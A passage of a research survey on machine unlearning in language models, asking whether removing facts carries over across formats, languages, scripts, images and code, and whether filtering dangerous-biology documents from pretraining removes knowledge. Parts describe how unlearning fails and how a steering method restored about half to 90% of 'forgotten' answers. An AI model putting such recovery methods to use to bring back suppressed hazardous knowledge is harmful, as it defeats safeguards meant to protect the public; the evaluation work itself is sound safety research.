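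Ye and colleagues see two patterns of failure. In the first, which they call cross-task transfer failure, refusal training and DPO work best on questions, which resemble their training data, and get weaker as the format differs more from that data. The model has learned to refuse a certain kind of prompt, and a list of options is a different kind.

Gradient ascent and NPO work about as well on questions as on fill-in-the-blank prompts, although their training data contained neither. They work less well when the answer must use different tokens from those in the training data. Making "1947" less likely after Stephen King's name does not directly change the probability of a multiple-choice option's letter or of the separate characters 1, 9, 4 and 7. Ye and colleagues call this unseen token generalization failure.

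The spelling test is better evidence for this second pattern than multiple choice, which also shows the model the right answer. The spelling test keeps the question and the fact the same and changes only the output, and the effect of gradient ascent shrinks by about two thirds. However, the effect of refusal training shrinks by about as much, even though that method doesn't target the answer's tokens. Spelling out an answer is an unusual request, so the unfamiliar task may account for some of the decline under both methods.

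Correcting for guessing would make the fall on multiple choice somewhat larger. If every item had four options, the fall would rise from 20% to about 31%, which is still much smaller than the fall on blanks.

### Transfer or general damage?

A drop in performance in another format counts as removal only if the model keeps the facts it should keep. Refusal training lowered performance on questions in the retain set nearly as much as on those in the forget set. Much of what the model had learned was to refuse questions, and Ye and colleagues noticed that it sometimes refused ones that had nothing to do with the person it was supposed to forget.

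Subtracting the fall on the retain set gives a rough measure of selective removal. For refusal training this leaves 10 points on questions, 5 on blanks and less than half a point on multiple choice. For gradient ascent it leaves 34 points on questions, 28 on blanks, 12 on multiple choice and 10 on spelled-out answers. Gradient ascent was far more selective, and its selective effect on multiple choice was about a third as large as on questions.

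The results for a second model, Mistral 7B, would be misleading without a retain set. After NPO, Mistral had mostly lost the ability to spell out answers. Right answers became 80% less likely when it had to spell them out, but spelled-out answers about people in the retain set also became 72% less likely. Without that second figure, the 80% fall would look like more than complete transfer, since the fall on ordinary questions was 53%. On multiple choice, refusal training made right answers 11% less likely on the forget set and 12% less likely on the retain set, so it removed nothing selectively.

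The damage also depends on format. Refusal training and DPO had little effect on Llama 3's scores on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (truthfulness). Scores fell significantly on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers, so testing only with multiple-choice questions would have missed most of the harm.

### The invented authors of TOFU

Joshi, Saha and colleagues ran the first version of this test in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations* (2024). They used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the pairs and then make it unlearn some. Joshi and colleagues tested the model with questions rewritten as fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice, analogies and other formats, but used the original questions for both fine-tuning and unlearning.

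Because the authors are invented, the model's score before fine-tuning shows how well it does with no knowledge of them. The table gives results for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, after 24 steps of gradient difference on 200 of the questions. Question scores measure overlap with the right answer, fill-in-the-blank scores are probabilities, and multiple-choice scores are the share correct.

| Test | Before learning about the authors | After learning | After unlearning |
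|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, forget set | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Blanks, forget set | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| Four-option multiple choice, forget set | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Questions, retain set | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.42 |

After unlearning, the model's score on questions returned exactly to its original level, but on fill-in-the-blank prompts the model kept about four fifths of what it had gained from fine-tuning. Anyone who tested only with questions would have wrongly concluded that the model was back to its original state. The multiple-choice score fell nearly to its original level, but fine-tuning had raised it by only six points, so this result is weak evidence either way.

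The last row undermines the result as a demonstration of unlearning, because the model also lost nearly all it had learned about the authors it should have kept. Plain gradient ascent did even more harm. After 30 steps, the score on forget-set questions had dropped from 0.93 to 0.14 and the multiple-choice score from 0.65 to 0.49, both well below those of a model that had never been trained on the authors. Llama 2 now answered some questions by repeating the word "love". Even with a passage containing the answers in the prompt, its score fell from 0.57 to 0.21, so it was failing at answering questions and not only at recall.

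The blank prompts in this benchmark contain the original question and the beginning of the original answer, for example "Hina Ameen was born in". A model that gets the first few words of its answer wrong will fail the question, but it may still complete the sentence correctly when the prompt supplies those words. This could explain much of the difference between the two formats.

### Unlearning from sentences or from questions

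The studies described so far fix the training format of each method and vary the test format. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) varied the training format and kept the test format fixed. They took 200 facts that each model knew, such as which building a firm of architects had designed. They presented the facts for unlearning either as plain sentences or as questions with the options Yes, No and Unknown, and used such questions for the test in both cases.

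Their score measures how little the model's answer and its confidence in that answer still support the fact, with a maximum of 1 for complete removal. With gradient ascent on all of Llama 3's weights, unlearning from sentences scored 0.16 and unlearning from questions scored 0.80. Some of that difference again comes from damage to the model's other answers. It gave the same answers as before to 95% of questions about neighbouring facts after training on sentences, but to only 26% after training on questions. The model had originally answered Yes to every fact in the forget set, so when trained on questions it could meet the training objective just by avoiding the word Yes.

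NPO with LoRA allows a fairer comparison because it left most answers about neighbouring facts unchanged in both formats (99% and 94%). It scored 0.18 with sentences and 0.69 with questions. This is good evidence that mismatched training and testing formats can greatly weaken removal in Llama 3, where questions did better in nine of ten combinations of method and training setup. Results were less consistent for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, where questions did better in only five of ten combinations and NPO with LoRA scored 0.39 with sentences and 0.06 with questions.

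### Claims from scientific papers

SciUnlearn, a benchmark by Paul and colleagues, comes closest to the case of knowledge learned from papers. Its papers come from Dolma, the text collection used to train the OLMo models, so OLMo was very probably trained on them. The benchmark has 170 claims from 76 computer science papers, with further sets from medicine and from retracted papers. To check that OLMo 3 had learned the material, the researchers discarded claims it could not reliably answer questions about. The remaining items form two forget sets, which the researchers unlearned one at a time.

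After unlearning on the test items with gradient difference and LoRA, exact-match accuracy fell from 94% to 58% on those items and from 89% to 88% on the claims. At first sight, unlearning had removed knowledge of the test items but not of the claims.

This is not a format gap in the sense of ORT, however. Both sets contain 138 multiple-choice items, 101 true-or-false items, 127 blanks and 170 items that pair an assertion with a reason. They differ in wording, not in format. The forget set already covered four formats at once, and removal still hardly reached new wordings in those same formats. Here are the errors after unlearning on the first set:

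| Format | Errors on the unlearned set | Errors on the reworded set |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 15% | 7% |
| True or false | 67% | 0% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 39% | 17% |
| Assertion and reason | 51% | 18% |

The true-or-false row suggests a simpler explanation for part of the result, which is that the model learned to favor one reply. In the example from Paul and colleagues, one item states the claim correctly, so the answer is "True", and its partner misstates the claim, so the answer is "False". A model that has merely learned to reply "False" will fail the first item and pass the second. Consistent with this, OLMo called true statements false under all five methods in other printed examples. When the researchers unlearned the second set instead, the errors swapped sides, with 50% on that set and 1% on the other. If the benchmark splits most true-or-false items in this way, these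 items show that the model changed its reply but provide little evidence about whether it lost the claim.

Leaving those items out narrows the gap but does not close it. In each of the other three formats, the model made more than twice as many errors on the unlearned wording as on the new one. Paul and colleagues also measured how much unlearning raised the loss on each item, which is more sensitive than counting errors. For computer science, the loss rose by 2.89 on the unlearned items and by 0.57 on the reworded ones. For medicine, it rose by 7.84 and 0.36.

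The researchers took ten multiple-choice questions and put each question's four options in all 24 possible orders. The model got 227 of the 240 versions right before unlearning and 114 afterwards. The decline was spread across all positions, so the model's answers had not simply moved from one letter to another.

One LoRA run in the opposite direction was an exception by exact match, but not by the researchers' count of errors in each format. After unlearning on the second set, exact match fell more on the first set (from 94% to 78%) than on the second (from 89% to 84%), but the first set had only 45 errors out of 536, compared with 104 on the second. Many of the lost exact matches may therefore be correct answers in slightly different words. When the researchers changed all the weights instead of using LoRA, the usual pattern appeared in both directions.

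Real exceptions came from Llama 3 when the researchers combined NPO with training on retain material. On medical claims, accuracy fell from 72% to 27% on the unlearned set and from 56% to 15% on the reworded one, which is full transfer. Scores on the claims to be kept rose, but MMLU accuracy dropped from 65% to 47%. Because the model had been trained on retain material, good scores on that material were not evidence that the rest of its knowledge was intact. Gradient difference on the same claims barely changed MMLU accuracy, but it also left accuracy on the reworded set unchanged.

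Paul and colleagues also wrote 50 open-ended questions, a format that the forget set did not contain. The average loss on the right answers rose from 1.39 to 2.59 after gradient difference, so the unlearning had some effect on this format. They reported no comparison with open-ended questions on other topics, and without one it is unclear how much of the rise was general damage to the model.

### From papers to multiple choice with RMU

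In WMDP, unlearning on papers also removes knowledge tested with multiple-choice questions, even though this is a larger change of format than any in these tests. The usual setup, which *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also follows, takes the retain set from Wikipedia.

Doshi and Stickland measured accuracy on the biology questions before and after unlearning with RMU. Accuracy fell from 66% to 15% for Zephyr, a version of Mistral 7B, and from 71% to 11% for Llama 3. Both final scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because the models often gave no valid answer. When they did, Zephyr was right 39% of the time and Llama 3 was right 30% of the time, which implies that both gave a valid answer to little more than a third of the questions.

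General damage to the model does not explain the result for Zephyr. Zephyr was the only case in which Doshi and Stickland found no noticeable drop in either MMLU or a test of following instructions, and its ability to predict ordinary web text hardly changed. Llama 3 did lose some general ability. Unlearning with newer methods also carries over from one format to another. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* lowered WMDP accuracy more than RMU did on both Llama 3 and the larger Yi-34B, with slightly higher MMLU scores.

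Unlearning in one format can lower accuracy in another without erasing the knowledge. Doshi and Stickland found that rewording the questions restored part of the lost accuracy, and that further training on unrelated web text restored nearly all of it. They conclude that the model had learned a filter that stops it from answering. If so, the filter responds to the subject of the prompt, which would explain why unlearning from papers about viruses also affects multiple-choice questions about viruses.

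WMDP and ORT differ in more than the method. WMDP removes a whole field with its own vocabulary, while ORT removes one person at a time and keeps similar people. A crude change that disables everything that sounds biological would count as a success on WMDP, but an equally crude change would fail on ORT because it would also remove the people who should be kept. Running RMU on ORT would separate the effect of the method from that of the topic, but Ye and colleagues did not include RMU in their comparison.

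### Separate copies or a cheap change in output?

The format gap may exist because the model stores separate copies of a fact for different formats, and unlearning deletes only one of them. Alternatively, the model may store the fact once, and unlearning may make only the smallest weight change that stops the model from producing the fact in the forget set's format.

The reversal curse gives some support to separate storage, since a fact and its reverse often behave like two entries. Paul and colleagues also found that papers the model got wrong in both forget sets tended to have fewer citations than papers it got wrong only in the unlearned set. They suggest that other papers repeat a much-cited claim, which gives the model more redundant knowledge of it. This evidence is weak because the pattern held in only 9 of 12 comparisons. OLMo also got 11% of the reworded items wrong before any unlearning,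 so it could get a paper wrong in both sets without any transfer.

The results on ORT are evidence against the idea that a model stores a separate copy of a fact for each format. Gradient ascent on running text carried over well to questions, which it should not have done if statements and questions relied on separate copies. It failed most clearly on spelled-out answers. Web pages rarely spell out an author's year of birth one digit at a time, so a model is unlikely to have learned a separate copy of the fact in that format. The model must be converting the fact it already has, so unlearning must have left enough of that fact to convert.

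Simple changes in output explain more of the evidence, since each method made the change that lowered its loss. Gradient ascent made the answer's own tokens less likely but did not suppress different tokens. Refusal training taught the model to refuse questions, including ones it should have answered. The models of Wei and colleagues could avoid "Yes", and those of Paul and colleagues could switch to "False". RMU's loss contains no output tokens, so it could not be lowered simply by changing which tokens the model produced, and RMU's effect extended to a format that its training data never contained. Concept redirection, which Ye and colleagues propose as a remedy, also acts inside the model instead of on its replies.

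This explanation also has limits. Gradient ascent had a selective effect of about 12 points on multiple choice in Llama 3, and there should have been no such effect if unlearning changed only the output. Some of the change therefore reached whatever the formats share.

### Why shared storage does not make removal carry over

Suppose a model's score in a format is s × r, where s is how strongly the weights encode the fact and r is how well the model can express it in that format. In an invented example, s is 1, and r is 1 for both questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts. A developer uses gradient ascent on questions to bring the question score down to 0.25. Lowering either s or r for questions reduces that score, so gradient ascent lowers both, and halving each is enough. The score on blanks falls to 0.5, because s has halved and r for blanks has not changed. The question score drops by 75%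 and the blank score by 50%, so the transfer is two thirds, even though the model stores the fact only once.

Protecting other knowledge can widen the format gap. Suppose the weights behind s also help the model with facts in the retain set, for instance by recognising names. Training on the retain set will then hold s near 1, so the whole reduction must come from r for questions. The score on blanks stays at 1, and the transfer is zero.

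Even when a model has learned a fact in a way that serves every format, unlearning can be confined to one. To answer in a given format, a model has to recognise the subject, retrieve the fact and express it in the required form, so disrupting any one of these steps is enough to make it fail in that format. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, varied text helped because linking each attribute to the person's name was an efficient way to fit many wordings at once. A forget set in one format puts no similar pressure on the model to undo that link.

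*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) comes close to testing this directly, using multiple-choice questions and LLaVA, a model that takes both images and text. When LLaVA learned each question with the options in a single order, it mostly memorised that version of the question. The researchers then taught it the questions in four orders, so that it learned the content, and unlearned them in the original order alone. Of the questions from the ScienceQA benchmark that the unlearned models got wrong in the original order, they answered 25% correctly in every other order, compared with 6% for a model that had never trained on those questions. Unlearning had therefore missed some of what the models learned from the extra orders. On another benchmark, MMBench, there was hardly any difference (9% and 7%).

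Results on learning still give some evidence about removal. In the models of Kim and colleagues, editing one direction of a fact changed the other direction only if the model represented the two together. So shared storage may be necessary but not sufficient for a change to carry over. But the researchers replaced facts with new ones instead of removing them, and none of the benchmarks above removes a fact in one direction and tests it in the other. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses reversed questions, but it puts both directions in the forget set.

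Llama 2 learned about the invented authors in TOFU from a single set of questions and unlearned them with the same questions, but it could still fill in blanks about them. This suggests that a fact from an obscure paper is not necessarily easier to remove, even though it appears in fewer forms in the training data and the model may have fewer ways to retrieve it.

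## Does removal carry over to other languages, images and program code?

Removal usually carries over only partly to other languages and hardly at all from text to images. When Skow and colleagues made models unlearn facts in the language the models had learned them in, the models lost at least 90% of the knowledge in between 18% and 71% of the other languages, depending on the method. There is no direct evidence yet for program code, only studies of learning that suggest what to expect.

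Switching to another language, images or program code changes a query more than turning a question into a fill-in-the-blank prompt. A translated question may share no words with the forget set, a picture can replace the subject's name, and a program has to use a fact that isn't in the request.

### Testing 174 languages

Skow and colleagues call their dataset the Cross-Lingual Unlearning Tensor. A tensor is a table with any number of dimensions. The main dimensions here are the language in which a model learns a fact, the language in which it unlearns the fact, and the languages of the question and the answer. One entry might cover a fact learned and unlearned in Spanish, with the question and answer in Swahili. The researchers call each pairing of question and answer languages a route.

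Many of the facts come from TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned three small multilingual models separately in each of 27 languages, producing 81 models, and applied three unlearning methods to each. The test questions cover 174 combinations of language and script, but the researchers ran only selected parts of the full set of possible experiments.

Their floor is again the score of a model that never trained on the forget set, so the share of the learned advantage that remains after unlearning is

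R = (p_unlearned − p_never) / (p_before − p_never)

where p is the average probability of the right answer. Suppose the probability is 0.60 before unlearning, 0.20 afterwards, and 0.10 in the model that never learned the facts. R is then 0.10/0.50, or 20%, so unlearning removed 80% of what the model had learned.

| Method | Removed, question in another language | Removed, question and answer in another language | Languages with at least 90% removed | Left in the worst language |
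|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO | 91.0% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| Gradient difference | 96.4% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 91.1% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

Skow and colleagues summarise these results as showing that less than 20% of alternative routes close as fully as the trained one. That matches the table's results for RMU but not for the other two methods. Part of the difference may come from the 90% criterion, which is looser than the 97–100% removal on the trained route.

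Gradient difference has the best figure, but a figure above 100% means that right answers became less likely than in a model that had never learned the facts. This suggests that the method did some damage to the model's answers in other languages as well as removing the facts.

Translating only the question made little difference. The gaps were larger when the answer also had to be in another language, which fits the earlier finding that gradient ascent and NPO work less well when an answer uses different tokens. Knowledge also remained in widely used languages. Under RMU, the most knowledge remained in Russian for 27 of 70 models and in English for 10.

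### Facts learned in several languages

Many facts about famous people appear on the web in dozens of languages. Skow and colleagues came closer to this case by fine-tuning each of nine models on the same facts in six languages, then using SimNPO to unlearn them in only one. On average, this removed 12% to 28% of the knowledge in the other five languages, depending on the model. The same method removed about 82% when a model had learned the facts in a single language.

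Training in each language probably gives the model a more direct way to reach the answer in that language, and unlearning in another language leaves much of that route intact. English was the best single language to unlearn in for eight of the nine models, but even in those eight, doing so removed only 23–36% of the knowledge in the other languages. A fact from an obscure English paper should be closer to the one-language case, while a celebrity's birthplace should be closer to the six-language case.

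Developers could translate the forget set into every language, but this has a drawback. The table gives averages over the nine models, tested in all six languages.

| Languages used for unlearning | Forgotten facts still answered in full | Unreadable or degenerate answers about those facts |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 55% | 3% |
| The best three | 20% | 13% |
| All six | 14% | 17% |

The researchers also developed COVER, a method for choosing a few languages to unlearn in. It measures how similarly the model represents harmless sentences and their translations, then picks languages that should together cover the rest. On new sets of invented authors, unlearning in the languages COVER picked left 8–27% less knowledge in the remaining languages than unlearning in an average choice of three languages. With human translations of real news documents, the improvement was 6% or less.

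### The same language in another script

Hindi is usually written in the Devanagari script, but people also write it in Latin letters. Skow and colleagues used this to change a question's script while keeping its language, meaning and expected answer the same.

In one example, a model was asked which genre an invented author mainly writes in. After unlearning with questions in Latin script, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin script, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Devanagari. Across 16 runs, both SimNPO and RMU suppressed answers much more when the unlearning and test questions used the same script.

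All the answers were in Devanagari, so a change of output tokens cannot explain this gap. Unlearning must have depended partly on how the question was written. The result also limits what one can infer from RMU's success on biology papers and multiple-choice questions, which share a technical vocabulary.

It is harder to reconcile with the 91–96% removal for questions in another language. The Hindi runs stopped after a fixed 100 updates, whereas the main experiment stopped updating each model once it had lost about 95% of the knowledge on the trained route. The sizes of the two gaps are therefore not directly comparable.

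### Unlearning in a language the model can barely answer in

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) also varied the unlearning language independently of the learning language. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and fine-tuned a separate model in each language. They then used DPO to train each model to answer "I don't know" to questions about two of TOFU's 200 authors. Another model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. They repeated the experiment with five different pairs of authors.

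The table gives their results for Qwen2.5, with every test in the language in which the model had learned the facts.

| Language of learning | Score before unlearning | Fall after unlearning in that language | Fall after unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 90 | 86 | 41 |
| Turkish | 99 | 95 | 55 |
| Russian | 95 | 90 | 10 |
| Chinese | 82 | 77 | 0 |

Surprisingly, unlearning in English removed more than half of what the Turkish-trained model could answer in Turkish, even though the model had scored only 11 on English questions before unlearning.

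The model apparently processed the English questions correctly and retrieved the facts, but could not output them in English. To test this, Xiang and colleagues asked questions in one language and instructed the model to answer in the language in which it had learned the facts. For the English-trained model, this raised scores by 61 points on German questions and by 27–30 points on Chinese, Russian and Turkish ones. Language pairs with larger gains also tended to show more transfer in unlearning (correlation 0.50).

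The researchers conclude that both script and language family matter. German shares both with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian shares only the family, and Chinese shares neither. The evidence for script is fairly strong, but the evidence for family is weaker because it rests mainly on comparing Russian with Chinese. When the model had learned and unlearned the facts in English, scores fell by 9 points in Russian and 4 in Chinese, but the confidence intervals overlap. Because the study tested only one language for each combination, some other feature of Turkish or Russian could also be responsible.

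The effect of script may be due to names. An author's name generally looks the same in English, German and Turkish but different in Russian and Chinese, so unlearning tied to the written name would carry over between languages that use the Latin alphabet. The Hindi result also fits this explanation.

### Do the two language studies conflict?

The two studies mostly measure different things. Skow and colleagues report the share of accessible knowledge that disappears, and their main results concern a model that learns and unlearns in one language and is then questioned in another. Xiang and colleagues report drops in points, and their largest cross-language effects occur when a model unlearns in a second language and is questioned in the original one.

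The two studies' designs overlap where a model learns and unlearns facts in English and then answers in another language. In that case, the models tested by Xiang and colleagues lost 4–9 points from initial scores of only 10–15, or 29–64% of the score. These shares would be larger after subtracting what a model would score without knowing the facts. Both studies therefore found partial removal, and differences in models, methods and scoring could explain the remaining difference in size.

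### Similar words or similar facts?

An earlier measurement suggests that unlearning depends more on a sentence's wording than on the fact it expresses. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, calculated how the weights of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model would change to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris", and compared that change with the one for the same sentence in other languages. The similarity was 54% for German, 48% for Spanish, 16% for Russian and 4% for Portuguese.

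Sondej and Yang attribute the higher figures to words that resemble English ones, such as German "ist" and Spanish "es" for "is". That doesn't easily explain the result for Portuguese, which closely resembles Spanish and spells "Paris" as English does, or the strong effect of English unlearning on Turkish.

The weight change for the English sentence "The capital of Spain is Madrid" was 84% similar to the one for the Paris sentence, closer than any of the four translations. In this example, unlearning the Paris fact would harm a different fact in the same wording more than the same fact in another language. But this is only one example, and the researchers compared weight changes instead of asking the model questions after unlearning.

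### Restoring answers by steering

If unlearning mainly affects how a model expresses a fact, undoing that change should bring the answers back. Xiang and colleagues first compared activations before and after unlearning and found that they stayed close through the early and middle layers but diverged in the late ones, which prepare the output. A second analysis fit this pattern less well, since activations for Chinese questions had clearly separated by the tenth layer.

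They then tried to reverse the change without any further training, using a technique called steering:

1. They took the model that still knew every author and made a copy unlearn a different group, drawn from the retain set.
2. They gave both versions the same English questions and recorded how their activations differed. Scaled to length one, this difference gave a direction g for each layer.
3. They returned to the original unlearned model and subtracted this direction at three consecutive layers while it answered questions about the forgotten authors.

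The last step replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − α‖h‖g

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and α sets the strength of the steering.

Steering recovered about 50% of the lost performance in Qwen2.5 and 90% in Gemma 2. Random directions of the same size had a much smaller effect. Directions calculated from English questions also restored answers in the other four languages, and the same pattern appeared after unlearning with gradient ascent and NPO.

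This is strong evidence that the knowledge was suppressed. The directions came from other authors, so they could not have supplied the missing answers, and the answers must still have been in the weights. The percentages are upper limits because the researchers chose the strength and number of layers that worked best on the forgotten questions. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which ordinary chatbot users lack but someone running a downloaded model has.

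### Naming the subject or showing a picture

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so users can ask about a person by name or by photograph. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, tested whether removing knowledge in one format also removes it in the other. Their benchmark, UNLINK-VL, covers 250 real people, landmarks, films and other subjects. One question asks where Taylor Swift was born, and its counterpart shows a photograph of her and asks where the person in the image was born. The unlearning texts come in the same two versions.

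The researchers kept only subjects that the models recognised both by name and from pictures. They used different pictures for unlearning and testing, so success could not depend on recognising one image. The table gives results for the 8-billion-weight Qwen3-VL after NPO updated all its weights. Before unlearning, accuracy on the forget set was 85.1% with names and 82.6% with pictures.

| Unlearned with | Tested with | Fall on the forget set | Fall on the retain set |
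|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Names | 35.3 points | 14.9 points |
| Names | Pictures | 11.6 points | 11.9 points |
| Pictures | Pictures | 37.4 points | 14.7 points |
| Pictures | Names | 22.2 points | 12.5 points |

Liu and colleagues measured removal as the fall in score relative to the starting score, across four methods and two ways of training. Removal was weaker by an average of 21.2 percentage points when models that had unlearned with names were tested with pictures, and by 12.2 points in the reverse case. A model with 32 billion weights showed the same asymmetry, the cause of which is unclear.

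Unlearning with names removed almost nothing selectively from picture questions. In the table, it did slightly more harm to questions about subjects the model should have kept (the retain set) than to those about subjects it should have lost (the forget set). Across the eight combinations of method and training, scores on the forget set never fell more than 2.6 points further than scores on the retain set, and in four they fell less.

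In the opposite direction, scores on the forget set fell by 1–11 points more than scores on the retain set, so some selective removal carried over. The retain set covers subjects related to the forgotten ones, which may be why its scores also fell so much. The models trained with LoRA mostly kept their scores on general tests.

### Forgetting a person along four routes

A user who doesn't know a person's name may start from an address, a fingerprint or a friend. For *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 60 people, each with about 24 images, including faces, fingerprints and documents. They fine-tuned models on direct questions about all 60, made the models unlearn five of them, and tested four ways of reaching the information.

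The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL with 4 billion weights. The unlearning method was a version of MMUnlearner, which changes only weights that matter for the people the model is meant to forget. Here, it changed weights only in the language part of the model.

| Route | What the model must do | Before learning about the people | After learning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute access | Give a detail from a name, face or fingerprint | 10.5% | 98.6% | 44.8% |
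| Identity access | Name the person from a detail, record or image | 20.9% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Identity binding | Confirm that two items belong to one person | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Identity reconstruction | Combine clues about relationships, details and images | 24.4% | 71.1% | 75.6% |

Anyone who asked only for details would conclude that the method had removed over half of the knowledge, but reconstruction had not declined at all. Accuracy on details about the people the model should still have known fell only from 100% to 93.7%.

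In the version with 8 billion weights, by contrast, unlearning removed about 89% of the accuracy the model had gained on reconstruction by learning about the people, and 93% of the gain on details. The model still scored 33.3% on reconstruction afterwards, compared with 14.3% on details. Sun and colleagues treat such differences as a sign that reconstruction survives, but this model had scored 28.9% on reconstruction before it learned about any of the people. Unlearning also did much more damage, as accuracy on the details of the retained people fell from 100% to 64%.

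The binding scores also require caution because the correct answer was always yes. In the smallest Qwen model, these scores rose from 42.5% to between 70% and 92.5% after unlearning, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a greater privacy risk. But the scores for retained people also rose, from 34% to between 54% and 74%, so the model may just have become more likely to answer yes.

The study is also relevant to the prediction that unlearning a fact in one direction may leave it intact in the other. The forget set contained direct questions about the people but none that gave a detail and asked for the person. Sun and colleagues selected person-detail pairs for which a model could answer questions in both directions before unlearning.

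| Qwen3-VL model | Person to detail, still correct | Detail to person, still correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| 4 billion weights | 40.0% | 100% |
| 8 billion weights | 4.0% | 60.0% |

Transfer to the reverse direction, measured as for the other formats, was about 0.4 in the smallest and largest models and zero in the middle one. This is direct evidence that unlearning can affect the two directions very differently. In one LLaVA model, however, every reversed answer disappeared while 20% of the pairs remained answerable in the forward direction, so reversed questions may not always be the better way to find leftover knowledge. These percentages are based on only five forgotten people.

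An update could also impair answers to text questions more than answers to image questions, or the reverse. Of the questions it had answered correctly before, the smallest Qwen model still answered 25% of the text questions about details and 48% of the image questions after an update to its language part. For a larger LLaVA model, these figures were 74% for text and 54% for images after an update to its vision part.

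Testing several cues finds more surviving details than testing one. The smallest Qwen model gave 25% of the details correctly when prompted with names, 41% with fingerprints and 55% with faces, and it gave 71% correctly for at least one of the three. Some of these correct answers were probably guesses or common answers, since many people share details such as gender and nationality. Unique details such as identity numbers were much less likely to survive.

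### From documentation to working programs

Programmers often want a model to write code using a function described in documentation. *CodeUpdateArena* (2024) tests this with invented changes to functions, each paired with programming problems that require the new version. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, gives the example of a sorting function that gains an option to reverse the order. One score is the share of programs that pass tests that can be passed only by using the changed function. Another measures whether the model can still solve unrelated programming problems.

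In experiments on three models, one of two simple methods did far better than placing a description of the change in the prompt. According to the benchmark paper, this differs from earlier findings on editing facts about people and other entities. It also differs from the reversal curse, which largely disappears when the fact is in the prompt. A model can fail to program with a description that is in its prompt, so a failed programming test after unlearning would be weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

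Researchers have applied unlearning to code, but they used code rather than prose as the material to unlearn. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) compares eight methods for making models forget outdated functions, using code that calls those functions. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) develops methods based on gradient ascent for removing sensitive data that code models have memorised. A brief literature search found no study that unlearns a fact from prose and tests whether the model can still use it in a program.

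The results on learning suggest the outcome would depend on how the model had learned to write the code. If it knew the fact only from prose, it would have to recall the fact before applying it, perhaps by writing it in a comment first. Removing that recall should then also prevent the model from writing the program, as with the birth-month tasks that relied on writing out the month. If the training data also contained programs that used the fact, the model could have a second way to produce it, much like the models that learned the same facts in six languages. Facts about popular software libraries are usually in this second group because the web contains both the libraries' documentation and code that calls them.

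How well removal carries over should also depend on the method. In the invented example of orvelin, the program has to contain the number 6.2, as the paper does, so gradient ascent on the paper may carry over better to code than to multiple choice. Refusal training may carry over badly, because a request for a simulation doesn't look much like the questions the model has learned to refuse.

*CodeUpdateArena* already contains most of what a direct test would need. Researchers could teach a model the changed functions, confirm that its programs pass the tests, and then make it unlearn the documentation. Rerunning the same programming problems would show how far the removal had carried over to code. Researchers could use the unrelated problems to check for general damage.

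## Does filtering documents out of training remove the ability to answer questions?

Filtering a topic out of training data can remove much of a model's ability to answer questions about it, in every question format researchers have tested. When O'Brien and colleagues left out documents about dangerous biology, their model's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank prompts fell to chance. Accuracy fell less on multiple choice, where the filtered model's margin over guessing was still more than half that of the unfiltered model.

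These experiments remove a topic wherever the filter finds it, whether in a paper, a news story or an exam. A developer could instead remove only the papers and keep the textbooks and forums, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

Unlike format gaps after unlearning, format gaps after filtering depend on which documents the filter misses and what formats those documents are in.

### How the biology filter works

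O'Brien and colleagues used the 24,453 documents that accompany the WMDP-Bio benchmark as examples of what to remove. Their filter has two stages:

1. **Keywords.** A Llama model extracted specialised terms from the papers, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers also required that papers on dangerous topics account for at least 40% of a term's occurrences in biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms and comes from 15,231 of the papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data.
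2. **Classifier.** The remaining documents go to ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned to recognise dangerous biology. The filter drops a document if the classifier gives any part of it more than about a 1% probability of being dangerous.

The strictest version of the filter dropped every pretraining document that contained at least two keywords, about 8% of documents, without running the classifier. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

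The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens from a mixture with more papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, fill-in-the-blank | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
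|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords only, with the classifier added for the final mixture | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

General ability hardly changed. Guessing would score 25% on biology in both formats. The multiple-choice test excludes questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the fill-in-the-blank test, the model scores each of the four possible answers without seeing the others.

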